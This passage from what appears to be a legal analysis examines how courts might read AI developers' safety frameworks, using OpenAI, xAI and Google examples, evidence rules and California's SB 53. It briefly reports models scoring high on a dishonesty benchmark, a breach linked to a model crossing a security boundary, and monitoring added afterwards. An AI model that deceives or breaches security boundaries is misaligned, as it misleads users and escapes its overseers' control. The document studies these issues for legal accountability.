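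These cases don't apply to private companies, but they offer a sensible way to assess OpenAI's note. The reading is official, since OpenAI published it in a system card, and it is at least reasonable. OpenAI's expertise adds less support, because working out how two columns of a table fit together doesn't take the technical knowledge needed to judge whether a model can act alone for days. Only the internal records can show whether OpenAI considered the reading carefully or chose it because it was convenient.

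OpenAI has a weaker claim to deference than an agency does. Courts defer to agencies partly because they presume that Congress wanted the agency to resolve such questions. OpenAI has no such authority over its customers or the public unless they agreed to it in a contract. The framework gives the SAG the final say on whether a model is covered, but not on what the safeguards column means.

Another justification for deference, that the people who wrote a rule may know best what they meant, runs into the objective theory.

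The comparison with *Christopher* isn't exact, because the late reading there would have made other people liable for things they had already done. OpenAI's late reading reduced its own obligations, so nobody faced unexpected liability, but anyone who had relied on the broader reading lost a protection they thought they had.

### Telling a clarification from a change

Suppose a shop promises free returns "within 30 days". If it later explains that it meant 30 days from delivery, not from purchase, it is clarifying the promise, because the original words left the starting date open. Explaining that it meant unopened goods only would add a condition. It is harder to say whether the shop is adding a condition if "unopened goods" appeared elsewhere on the receipt, in a sentence about why returns are expensive. OpenAI's autonomy condition is closest to this last case.

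Asking whether OpenAI had followed the narrower reading before, or told anyone about it, is more useful than asking whether the new wording would change the result for GPT-5.3-Codex. Resolving any real ambiguity changes the result for people who had understood the words the other way. OpenAI had no earlier High cyber model, so it had no public practice on this point, and the answer can only come from internal records.

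How OpenAI handled the revision may also be informative. Under the framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to leadership. If OpenAI put the autonomy condition through that process, its staff may have seen it as a change. If not, they either saw it as only an explanation or were in a hurry.

OpenAI's use of the label "clarification" shouldn't count for much. OpenAI called several revisions clarifications in version 2's change log, which Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on because it was incomplete. In February, OpenAI left the framework's text unchanged and put its explanation in the system card for a single model, where someone reading only the framework wouldn't see it.

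### Later improvements and Rule 407

If OpenAI rewrites the disputed line, a plaintiff may want to use the new version to prove what the old one meant. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 can prevent this. Under the rule, a plaintiff can't use a measure a company took after an injury to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the injury less likely. The rule exists so that companies can fix hazards without creating evidence against themselves.

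Rule 407 may also apply to rewritten contracts. In *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), a dispute over a daily payment under a car insurance policy, the customer pointed out that the insurer had later revised the clause. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court in Chicago, held that using the revision to argue about the original clause would violate the rule, because it would discourage companies from clarifying their contracts. Federal courts disagree about how far the rule applies to contract claims, so a court elsewhere might decide differently.

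Whether the revision expands or narrows the commitment could also matter. If OpenAI decided to require misalignment safeguards for every High cyber model, that would be the kind of improvement the rule protects. If it instead added the autonomy condition to the table, the change would not make any injury less likely, so the ordinary reason for excluding it as evidence would not apply. OpenAI could still rely on *Pastor* in that case, because Posner was concerned with making contracts clearer, not only safer.

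Rule 407 covers only what a company does after an injury, so it wouldn't exclude the February note from a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI published the note five months before the breach.

It would cover much of what OpenAI did in August. After the breach, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Hugging Face couldn't use these new requirements to prove that OpenAI had been negligent in July.

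But if OpenAI argued at trial that such monitoring was impractical, Hugging Face could use the August measures to show that it was feasible. OpenAI has estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which is expensive but evidently feasible. A judge might also admit the measures to contradict a witness who testified that the July monitoring was as good as it could have been, though judges are wary of applying that exception so broadly that the rule no longer has any effect.

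Rule 407 doesn't protect statements about the past just because they appear beside a description of improvements. In the August post, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other runs that used tools. That admission concerns its monitoring before the breach, not a measure taken afterward. Most federal courts treat post-accident investigations similarly, so the rule would probably not exclude the factual findings in OpenAI's technical report.

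If California's attorney general sued in state court, the state's version of the rule, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, would apply. It excludes evidence of later precautions only when that evidence is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. Neither rule prevents an investigator from requesting the records.

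## Reading unclear wording against the company that wrote it

Sometimes no draft or email explains an unclear promise, because the people who wrote it never thought about the question that later mattered. A court still has to decide the case. Under a rule called contra proferentem (Latin for "against the one who puts it forward"), the court chooses the reasonable reading that is worse for the party that wrote the words.

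### The rule and the reasons for it

The standard US statement of the rule is section 206 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which Trans-Lex reproduces. When a court is "choosing among the reasonable meanings of a promise or agreement", it generally prefers the one that works against whoever supplied the words. The rule doesn't extend to unreasonable readings.

Under a California statute, *CA Civ Code § 1654* (Justia, 2024), courts read uncertain contract language "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". The Supreme Court of California cited this rule in a dispute over a barley sale. The buyer expected at least 10,000 sacks, but the seller argued that the symbol "H 10" in the contract limited delivery to what one rancher had grown that season.

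One reason for the rule is that a party that chose unclear words is at fault, since it could have chosen clearer ones. The other is to protect people who had no say in the wording. *The Law Of Contracts*, an older treatise by Page, resolves ambiguity in favor of a party that had no choice over the words, the arrangement of the sentences or even the punctuation. A California appeals court held in *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) that the rule applies "with particular force" to take-it-or-leave-it contracts, according to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 320. Interpretation*, a California jury instruction.

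After a negotiation, it can be hard to tell who caused an ambiguity. The California Supreme Court acknowledged this in *City of Hope v. Genentech* (2008), though it still let the jury hear about the rule. Safety frameworks rarely raise this problem, because the company wrote them itself. Even if a bank's lawyers draft a clause requiring OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI still wrote the unclear phrases in the framework.

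### When courts turn to the rule

Most courts apply contra proferentem last. California's statute applies the rule only to uncertainty "not removed by the preceding rules", so a judge must first try the other methods of interpretation and consider any admissible extrinsic evidence.

The US Supreme Court also called the rule one of "last resort" in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), as Inside Privacy's *U.S. Supreme Court Affirms the Necessity of Express Authorization for Class Arbitration* reported. An employee of a lighting retailer wanted to bring a claim in arbitration on behalf of a group of workers, and the company's arbitration agreement was unclear about whether he could. A federal appeals court applied California's rule and read the agreement against the company, but the Supreme Court reversed. Faegre Drinker (2019) explained that federal law required the company's actual consent to group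 arbitration, and that a rule that applies only when the agreement is ambiguous can't prove consent.

In a dissent, Justice Elena Kagan defended the rule, calling it "as even-handed as contract rules come", according to SCOTUSblog. If the employee had written the agreement, the same rule would have counted against him. The majority's decision rests on federal arbitration law, so it doesn't control how state courts interpret ordinary contracts, but its ranking of the rule matches California's statute.

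Insurance is the main exception. Clark's *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*, another older treatise, lists insurance policies among the documents that courts read against their author. Courts in many states now read an ambiguous policy clause against the insurer without first considering outside evidence. A safety framework resembles an insurance policy in that one company writes a single text for everyone and customers can't change it. But policyholders pay for the promises in a policy, while few people buy a chatbot subscription because of the company's safety framework.

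If a court considers extrinsic evidence before applying contra proferentem, a developer's records can keep the rule from applying. If OpenAI had emailed a bank before the two signed, explaining that "halt further development" covers only one model, the email would resolve the doubt and the court would not apply the rule. A court that followed the stricter insurance approach might not consider the email.

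A private memo normally wouldn't have the same effect. The records most likely to help the company are ones that customers saw, such as system cards and sales correspondence, or notes in a customer's own files showing that the customer shared the company's reading. Discovery is therefore risky for a plaintiff who already has a good argument from the published text.

### The case for applying it to safety frameworks

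The argument for using the rule is that a developer writes its framework alone and could easily make the unclear passages clear, while the people who depend on the framework can't negotiate its wording. The argument also requires that the framework, or a contract that includes it, contain promises. On this view, if one of those promises still has two reasonable readings after a court has considered everything else, the developer should bear the consequences.

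The premise that companies write their own commitments is hard to dispute. Companies get outside advice on the substance, but that doesn't make the advisers responsible for the wording. xAI, for example, worked with groups including SecureBio and RAND to identify which steps in making a biological weapon its models shouldn't help with.

The premise that the company could easily have avoided the ambiguity is true of some passages and not others. OpenAI could have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by adding a few words about autonomy to one line of a table. Defining "sufficiently minimize" would have been much harder, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the remaining risk. A missing number therefore isn't always a drafting fault, although the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticized updated frameworks because they "sometimes lack quantitative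 thresholds".

Ordinary subscribers have no say in the wording. A large bank might, since it could ask for its own safety terms before signing a contract.

The weakest premise is that a framework makes promises. Developers publish these documents as policies and fill them with phrases such as "we expect" and "we may". Contra proferentem helps a court choose between two meanings of a promise, but it can't turn a statement of plans into a promise.

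### Objections to using the rule

Someone injured in an AI-assisted cyberattack usually has no contract with the developer for a court to interpret. They could try to rely on a customer's contract, but they would have to show that it was meant to benefit people like them.

If they managed that, another California rule might help. Under *Code of Civil Procedure section 1864* (Public.Law), when two readings are otherwise equally proper, courts take the one that favors "the party in whose favor the provision was made". Safeguards against mass harm protect the public more than they protect a customer, but the word "party" is still an obstacle for someone who never signed anything.

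Negligence law has no equivalent of contra proferentem. The jury asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the framework is only part of the evidence. Unclear wording makes the framework weaker evidence, and because the plaintiff has to prove the case, the doubt often helps the company.

A more practical objection is that strict readings may lead companies to say less. A company that promises a score "below 50%" can lose a case that a company promising "acceptable risk" would win. This objection partly confuses strictness with contra proferentem, which penalizes only unclear wording. A developer can protect itself by writing a clear promise, which is at least honest even if it is weak. But the developer can also delete the promise. California's AI law limits how far developers can weaken or drop their promises, but it leaves them a lot of freedom to set the thresholds.

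### When the state seeks a penalty

If California tries to fine a developer for breaking its framework, two other principles favor the company. Fair notice is the constitutional principle that a government can't punish people under a rule that gave them no reasonable warning of what it prohibited. Lenity is a rule for interpreting laws that impose punishment. If a court has tried every other way to interpret the law and still can't tell what it covers, it chooses the reading that favors the defendant.

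These principles don't usually conflict with contra proferentem. The government normally writes the law it enforces, so reading an unclear law in the defendant's favor also means reading it against its author. Under California's AI law, the company writes the framework and the state enforces it. Reading unclear wording against its author therefore favors the state, even though the concern about punishment still favors the company.

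If a court found both readings of the disputed line about GPT-5.3-Codex reasonable and no record settled the matter, the line's meaning would depend on who sued. In a customer's contract case, the court would apply contra proferentem and require misalignment safeguards for every High cyber model. If the attorney general sought a $1 million fine over the same launch, the court would apply lenity and require those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

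The company's claim that it lacked fair notice is weaker than usual because it wrote the wording. The drug company in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* couldn't have clarified the Labor Department's regulation. OpenAI can clarify its framework whenever it likes, so a court may have little sympathy if the company says it was surprised by its own words. Accepting that defense could also reward bad drafting by letting developers escape fines when they write unclearly.

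The company still has a reasonable argument. It may have honestly believed the narrower reading, and a fine is a punishment, unlike an order to compensate a customer. The legislature decided to penalize developers that don't follow their frameworks, but it is much less clear that lawmakers meant to penalize those that don't follow the harshest reasonable reading of them.

Lenity may not fully apply, because it mainly concerns criminal law and California's fines are civil. Fair notice is the stronger defense, since courts have applied it to civil penalties too.

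Courts should probably decide what the framework means first, then ask separately whether the company had enough warning to deserve a fine. A court could adopt the stricter reading but decline to penalize the first violation, which would give the company clear notice before its next launch. Federal courts have sometimes handled unclear agency regulations this way.

Internal records matter a great deal in deciding whether OpenAI had warning of what the line required. If its staff wrote before the launch that the line required safeguards for every High cyber model, the company can't easily claim surprise. If they consistently wrote that it required safeguards only for High cyber models that also had autonomy, the records would support a claim of good faith, even though a court interpreting a contract might ignore them as evidence of private intentions.

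### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025) of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set an exact limit on dishonesty for deploying a model. The model's dishonesty rate had to be "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized the framework, and a version on LessWrong pointed out that the coding model was over the limit. The Information then reported that xAI had broken its policy. California's AI law was not yet in force, so xAI couldn't be fined under it for the release.

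Gallagher later wrote that xAI had justified the release by arguing that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. But xAI didn't argue this in the model card, which never mentioned the threshold. xAI argued instead that the high score wasn't dangerous. It wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, though it acknowledged that they could use it for general chat.

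A court would hardly need contra proferentem to reject a coding exception, because 71.9% is more than half and xAI attached no exception to the limit. The company has better defenses elsewhere in the framework. It said it "may utilize" its thresholds, so it could argue that it never promised to apply them. It also wrote that for a particular "type of release", the benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

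Whether coding models count as a "type of release" is open to argument, and here the rule would help a customer. As an example, xAI said it might release a model with dangerous cyber abilities to trusted parties for defense. But it offered Grok Code Fast 1 much more widely, through partner companies and its own service for businesses. xAI also did not weigh the model's benefits against the MASK result in the card.

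The next release, a general-purpose model, is a better test of contra proferentem. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. An instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21% and 54%, so the non-reasoning mode was still over the limit.

The limit could apply to the model's best mode or to every mode that customers can use. Both readings are reasonable, and xAI wrote the sentence. If no other evidence settled the question, the rule would favor the customer, and Grok 4 Fast would fail.

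A similar question arises over the test itself. In December, xAI copied the limit word for word into its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with California's law. The following April, it disclosed in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that it was using a "modified version" of MASK. A customer could argue that "MASK" in the framework meant the published test. The rule would support that reading unless xAI had told the customer about the modification before they signed.

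By June 30, 2026, xAI had dropped the limit. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) requires risks to stay within "acceptable levels" and gives no replacement number. The company was still measuring honesty with MASK in August, according to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Anyone who fears that strict readings lead companies to promise less could cite this as an example. But xAI also reorganized the document around the EU's code of practice, and it hasn't given a reason for dropping the limit.

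### Google's Deep Think update

Google's dispute involves a vague term. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) committed the company to assessing the risks of a new frontier model when it was first released externally, and to doing another assessment for later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini AI that uses more computation on hard problems. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google announced a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gallagher compared this with 31.1%, the score of the standard model, Gemini 3 Pro, but Deep Think had already scored 45.1% in December, according to Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025).

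The 31.1% figure may still be the right baseline. Google told Gallagher that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its evaluations of that model applied. If Google was relying on those evaluations, the relevant change is the difference between the updated system and the model it had tested.

Google then told Gallagher that it had also run additional safety evaluations. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that the framework hadn't required them. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% on the same test. Mowshowitz and *Gemini Takes the Lead* both reported that the new Deep Think was running on that model.

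Google's critics could also use contra proferentem to argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro was a "new frontier AI model", which Google had to assess on first release, however much its performance had improved. "New" could mean a model with a new name and new abilities, or only one built from a new foundational training run. The rule would favor the broader meaning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the training-run test, but Google published that definition in April, too late to inform anyone who had relied on the framework in February.

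However, the critics' case has a gap because Google promised in that passage to conduct an assessment, not to publish one. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro under the framework, and Mowshowitz reported that the model reached no new alert thresholds (Google's early-warning levels). If Google finished those tests before February 12, it may have complied on any reading, so the dated test results would be the most useful records.

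If Google hadn't finished them, a court would have to interpret "material increase in performance". "Performance" might mean general ability or only ability that affects safety. Google explained that it reassesses models because a material change may alter their risks, which supports the narrow reading. But it also said it looks for such changes with tests of coding, reasoning and languages, which supports the broad one. If the two readings were evenly balanced, the rule would favor the broad one.

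Google made the narrow reading explicit in April. It now reassesses a later version only if "we believe" the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. In the change log, Google mentions only "more detail" on risk management. A customer who signed earlier could argue that the old wording contained no condition about Google's beliefs.

The old version contained another exception, under which Google didn't have to repeat the steps of an assessment if an earlier one "is still appropriate". Because of contra proferentem, a court might judge this for itself instead of accepting Google's opinion, but the rule wouldn't settle whether the earlier assessment was in fact appropriate.

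The rule also can't determine how large an increase must be to count as "material". Suppose Google argues for a minimum of 20 points on some test and a customer argues for 10. If the court chooses 10 because Google wrote the policy, the next customer can argue for 5 by the same reasoning. Eventually every improvement would count and the word "material" would have no effect. That reading is unreasonable, so section 206 excludes it, but the section doesn't specify where the court should stop lowering the minimum.

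A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% is material on almost any view, so a court wouldn't need an exact threshold. To decide whether a rise from 31.1% to 36% is material, it would need evidence of how Google had treated earlier changes. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company concluded that the final version of that model was not a "material capability change" from an earlier version it had tested, though it still ran limited extra tests as a precaution. The scores behind that decision would show a difference that Google considered too small to be material. Records of an update that Google did reassess might show a difference it considered large enough, and the threshold would lie somewhere between the two.

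## How the use of records changes in negligence, deception and statutory cases

Google's old test scores would help a court decide what "material" means, but many lawsuits against AI developers won't depend on the meaning of a policy. Someone hurt in a cyberattack can argue that the developer was careless, and a regulator can argue that the developer misled the public. The same records may be used as evidence in those cases, but to prove different things.

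In the earlier example, a filter caught 94% of cyberattack requests when OpenAI's staff had wanted 98%. An engineer complained by email, but the Safety Advisory Group recorded that the safeguards were sufficient. In a contract case, the email is weak evidence of what the policy means, because the engineer had no authority to decide that.

### Negligence

In a negligence case, a company's own safety policy is evidence of what reasonable care required, but it doesn't set the legal standard. A company that promises extraordinary precautions isn't automatically negligent when it falls short of them, and a company can't lower the standard by adopting a weak policy.

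The engineer's lack of authority therefore matters much less. If the email reached someone who could have delayed the launch, it shows that OpenAI knew about the weakness. It also suggests that 98% was achievable, since staff don't usually set targets they think are impossible. A test in which another version of the filter reached 98%, with a note of the cost, would be better evidence that it was achievable.

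Past practice also becomes easier to use. If OpenAI had held back three earlier models until their filters reached 98%, the jury could ask why it treated this one differently, even if no customer knew about the practice. In a contract case, the customers' lack of knowledge would stop the practice from counting as a course of performance.

The minutes help OpenAI if they give reasons. Minutes showing that the SAG discussed the 94% result and judged the filter adequate in combination with monitoring would be evidence of care. The single line in the example shows only that the group reached a conclusion. Even if the minutes gave full reasons, jurors could find that the SAG sincerely but unreasonably believed the safeguards were sufficient.

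The victim must also prove that better safeguards would probably have prevented the attack. Suppose a 98% filter would have caught everything the 94% filter caught, plus four of the six requests in every hundred that the weaker filter missed. If the attacker's request was typical of those in the tests, the stronger filter would have had a two-in-three chance of blocking it, which meets the usual standard of "more likely than not". If the target had been 96%, the chance would have been one in three, and the claim would probably fail. This calculation overstates the chance that the stronger filter would have prevented the attack, because a real attacker can reword a blocked request and try again.

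OpenAI could also argue that it had no duty to protect the victim from someone else's crime. (The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, may test that argument.)

### Deception and Google's privacy setting

A deception case is about whether a public statement was false or misleading when the company made it. In a fraud claim, the plaintiff must also show that someone at the company knew it was. Consumer protection agencies can often win without proving knowledge, but evidence of it still strengthens their case.

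*Rodriguez v. Google* shows how a jury can use engineers' emails about unclear wording. Google described its Web & App Activity setting as controlling what it saved "in your Google Account". Users who had turned the setting off sued in 2020 because Google still collected data on what they did in other companies' apps. Google replied that the setting controlled only whether it linked the data to a person's account.

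The court dismissed the users' contract claim, so they went to trial on two privacy claims and a claim about unauthorized access to data. None of these was strictly a deception claim. But Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later explained in his *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026) that the violation "stemmed from Google's misrepresentations". Collecting the data was not unlawful in itself.

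In a 2019 message produced in discovery, an employee who worked on Gmail wrote that Google would need to change its wording to explain that it still logged data when the setting was off. Another employee wrote that "teams should not use user data at all if WAA is off", to match what most users expected. Other internal messages produced in discovery indicated that Google was being "intentionally vague" because the truth "could sound alarming to users".

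In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Seeborg found that the employees' concerns tended to show that the wording had more than one possible meaning. They could also show that Google had consciously decided to keep it vague, which was relevant because the users had to prove that Google had acted intentionally and in a "highly offensive" way. Google answered that several of the employees didn't know the setting well and were only suggesting technical improvements. Seeborg accepted that this was possible and left it to a jury to decide.

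An admission of deliberate vagueness, which would do little for a plaintiff in a contract case, helped these users get theirs to trial.

In the District Court's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Parties’ Motions in Limine* (2025), Seeborg admitted Google's research into how European users understood the setting, partly because Google had sent the findings to the person in charge of the setting in the United States. He excluded ten documents about Chrome's Incognito mode, reasoning that any evidence they gave of Google's motives concerned a different product. A plaintiff suing over an AI model's cyber safeguards could face the same objection to SAG minutes about biology, unless the minutes discussed wording that applied to both.

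At the trial, the users' lawyer, David Boies, took the jury through the engineers' emails about the privacy wording, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*. He also contrasted internal messages and surveys with the chief executive's 2018 testimony to Congress that users could clearly see what information Google had. In September 2025, the jury found Google liable on both privacy claims and awarded $425,651,947. That was about $4 for each of the 98 million class members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*. The foreperson told the lawyers that the consent language "should be a little more obvious".

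It is hard to know how much the emails contributed. The jury rejected the data-access claim and awarded no punitive damages, so it may not have accepted the worst interpretation of them. The foreperson's remark was about the public wording, which the jurors could have found unclear without reading any emails.

After the verdict, the users asked for an order to stop the collection and for $2.36 billion of Google's profits. Seeborg refused both in January 2026. Google had rewritten its disclosure to explain that it can collect data not associated with an account "regardless of these settings", and he thought this cured the main problem.

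An AI developer that lost a similar case might also be able to fix the violation by changing how it describes its safeguards, without changing the safeguards themselves. That wouldn't work in a negligence case, because the danger would be the same.

The verdict isn't final. Seeborg again declined to set it aside (MediaPost, *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google*, 2026), and Google filed a notice of appeal in September 2026 (MediaPost, *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict*, 2026).

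### SolarWinds and its internal assessments

SolarWinds, a software company, disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had compromised one of its products. In *SEC v. SolarWinds*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its security chief, Tim Brown. The SEC alleged, among other things, that a "Security Statement" on the company's website was untrue.

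Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the claims about the Security Statement continue (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*). SolarWinds had presented its access controls and password policy as strong, but the SEC alleged that Brown and the company knew both had scored poorly in internal audits and in assessments against a standard cybersecurity framework. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC v. SolarWinds Update* adds that a false statement on a public website can lead to liability under the securities laws if investors have access to it. Those laws also cover private companies that sell shares, so an AI developer could face such a claim without being listed on a stock exchange.

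Engelmayer looked at Brown's messages and his job to decide whether the SEC had adequately alleged that he knew of the problems. Brown was responsible for monitoring the company's security and spoke for it in public. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2024), the judge thought the "only rational inference" was that Brown knew of the problems. The head of an AI company's safety group would be in a similar position if they approved a system card after reading the test results. An engineer's knowledge is harder to use if the engineer had no part in the public statement, since courts disagree about when to combine what different employees knew.

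Engelmayer, however, dismissed claims about general marketing remarks in blogs and podcasts as "corporate puffery", according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*. Puffery is praise too general for a reasonable person to rely on. A developer's boast that it takes safety seriously would probably count as puffery, whereas a statement that it monitors every use of a model with tools would not.

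"Sufficiently minimize" falls somewhere between the two. Suppose OpenAI had written in the system card for the model in the filter example that every safeguard met its internal target. The engineer's email and the 94% test result would be strong evidence that this was false on launch day. If OpenAI had written only that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, it would have been expressing an opinion, and the minutes suggest that the SAG really held it. A plaintiff would then have to argue that OpenAI misled readers by omitting the missed target.

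A September test that revealed a weakness wouldn't make an August statement false if the weakness didn't exist in August. If the weakness did exist then, the statement was false, but the test doesn't show that anyone knew at the time. The company's position would get worse if it left the statement on its website for a year after the test.

The SEC dropped the SolarWinds case in November 2025, before trial. Engelmayer had decided only that the allegations were strong enough to go forward, so no court found that the Security Statement was false. Other judges can follow his reasoning but don't have to.

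### California's SB 53

When a law requires a company to follow its own framework, a court must interpret the framework before it can decide whether the company complied. The main example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

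The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards and the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses its own thresholds. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

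The founder of the Midas Project, which alleged the first violation, told Nolan that the law requires little of companies. In his view, a company can choose almost any plan and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

SB 53 also bars developers of frontier models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it, and bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators amended the bill to add this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

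The exception makes private beliefs relevant, which they normally aren't in a contract case. If OpenAI announced that it had followed its framework, emails showing that the staff involved sincerely believed this would support good faith. But the statement must also have been reasonable, so a court would look at what evidence they had. If the SAG had a memo listing two missing safeguards and nobody answered it, a sincere belief wouldn't be enough.

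The exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework can still face a penalty for failing to follow it, although it might argue that it lacked fair notice. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, SAG minutes could show that OpenAI sincerely believed its safeguards requirement depended on autonomy. That would help OpenAI defend its public claim to have complied, but it wouldn't establish that the requirement did depend on autonomy.

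Evidence of commercial pressure could also be relevant to good faith. Gallagher quoted Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as writing that the old version of the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. A lawyer could use this remark to question a finding that a model was below a threshold. But a motive to reach the wrong answer doesn't prove that the finding was wrong, and Karnofsky also said he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

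Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalties depend on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation, so internal records could affect the size of a fine even when they don't help interpret the framework. For example, skipping a required test would look more severe if an email showed that an executive did it knowingly than if the records showed a scheduling mistake.

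The law also leads companies to create and keep records. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. They must also let employees who work on serious safety risks report violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. After receiving these updates, a director would find it hard to claim that nobody had told the board about a reported violation.

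The summaries might help a company too. Suppose OpenAI explained in eight of them that it applied a safeguard only to autonomous models, and state officials never objected. That would strengthen an argument that OpenAI had no warning of a stricter reading. It would not be a course of performance, because the state has no contract with OpenAI and the office that receives the summaries doesn't enforce the law.

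People injured by an AI model can't collect SB 53 penalties, but they keep their other legal remedies, and the law might help them in a negligence case. California courts can presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent if the violation caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. A plaintiff could argue that the court should presume negligence because the developer broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework.

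That would make the framework much more than evidence. The developer would answer that SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, and the legislature did state its intent "to create more transparency". But in the same sentence it wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The argument is plausible but untested.

### New York, Europe and federal preemption

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had stricter record-keeping rules than California's law. It required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, and enough detail about their tests for an outsider to repeat them, for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward. These details would be especially useful in a dispute over a threshold, because another expert could check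 whether the company had scored the model fairly.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. Lawyers should therefore check the record-keeping duties in the amended text rather than the June version. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

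The European Union's code of practice goes further in requiring companies to explain their decisions. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them with fines since August 2026.

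A model report could be better evidence of what "acceptable" means than SAG minutes, because the developer has to give reasons to a regulator that can question them. It might also expose inconsistencies in the developer's positions. If OpenAI told the AI Office that a launch was safe only because of a particular filter, it would struggle to argue credibly in a California court that the filter was optional.

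Federal law could preempt (override) the state statutes. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt those laws. Gallagher noted that the recommendation included no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

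It would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge to undo SB 53. An executive order and a set of recommendations can't do it. Negligence and deception claims rest on older, more general laws, so they might survive even if SB 53 didn't, depending on how broadly Congress wrote any preemption.

### Using a fuller policy to interpret a thinner one

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, whose organization tracks companies' safety promises, described it as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI also has a compliance framework, and both companies kept their fuller voluntary policies. A court may therefore have to decide whether those policies, and the records of how staff applied them, can help show what the compliance frameworks mean.

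The case for using internal records is strongest against OpenAI. When it announced its compliance framework, OpenAI wrote that the document "applies relevant parts" of the approach in the Preparedness Framework, which gives readers reason to consult that older policy. OpenAI also promises in the new document to keep risk within "acceptable levels", a phrase nobody can apply without knowing what the company accepts. If the Safety Advisory Group makes one decision per launch and OpenAI relies on it under both documents, the group's minutes record how the company applied both.

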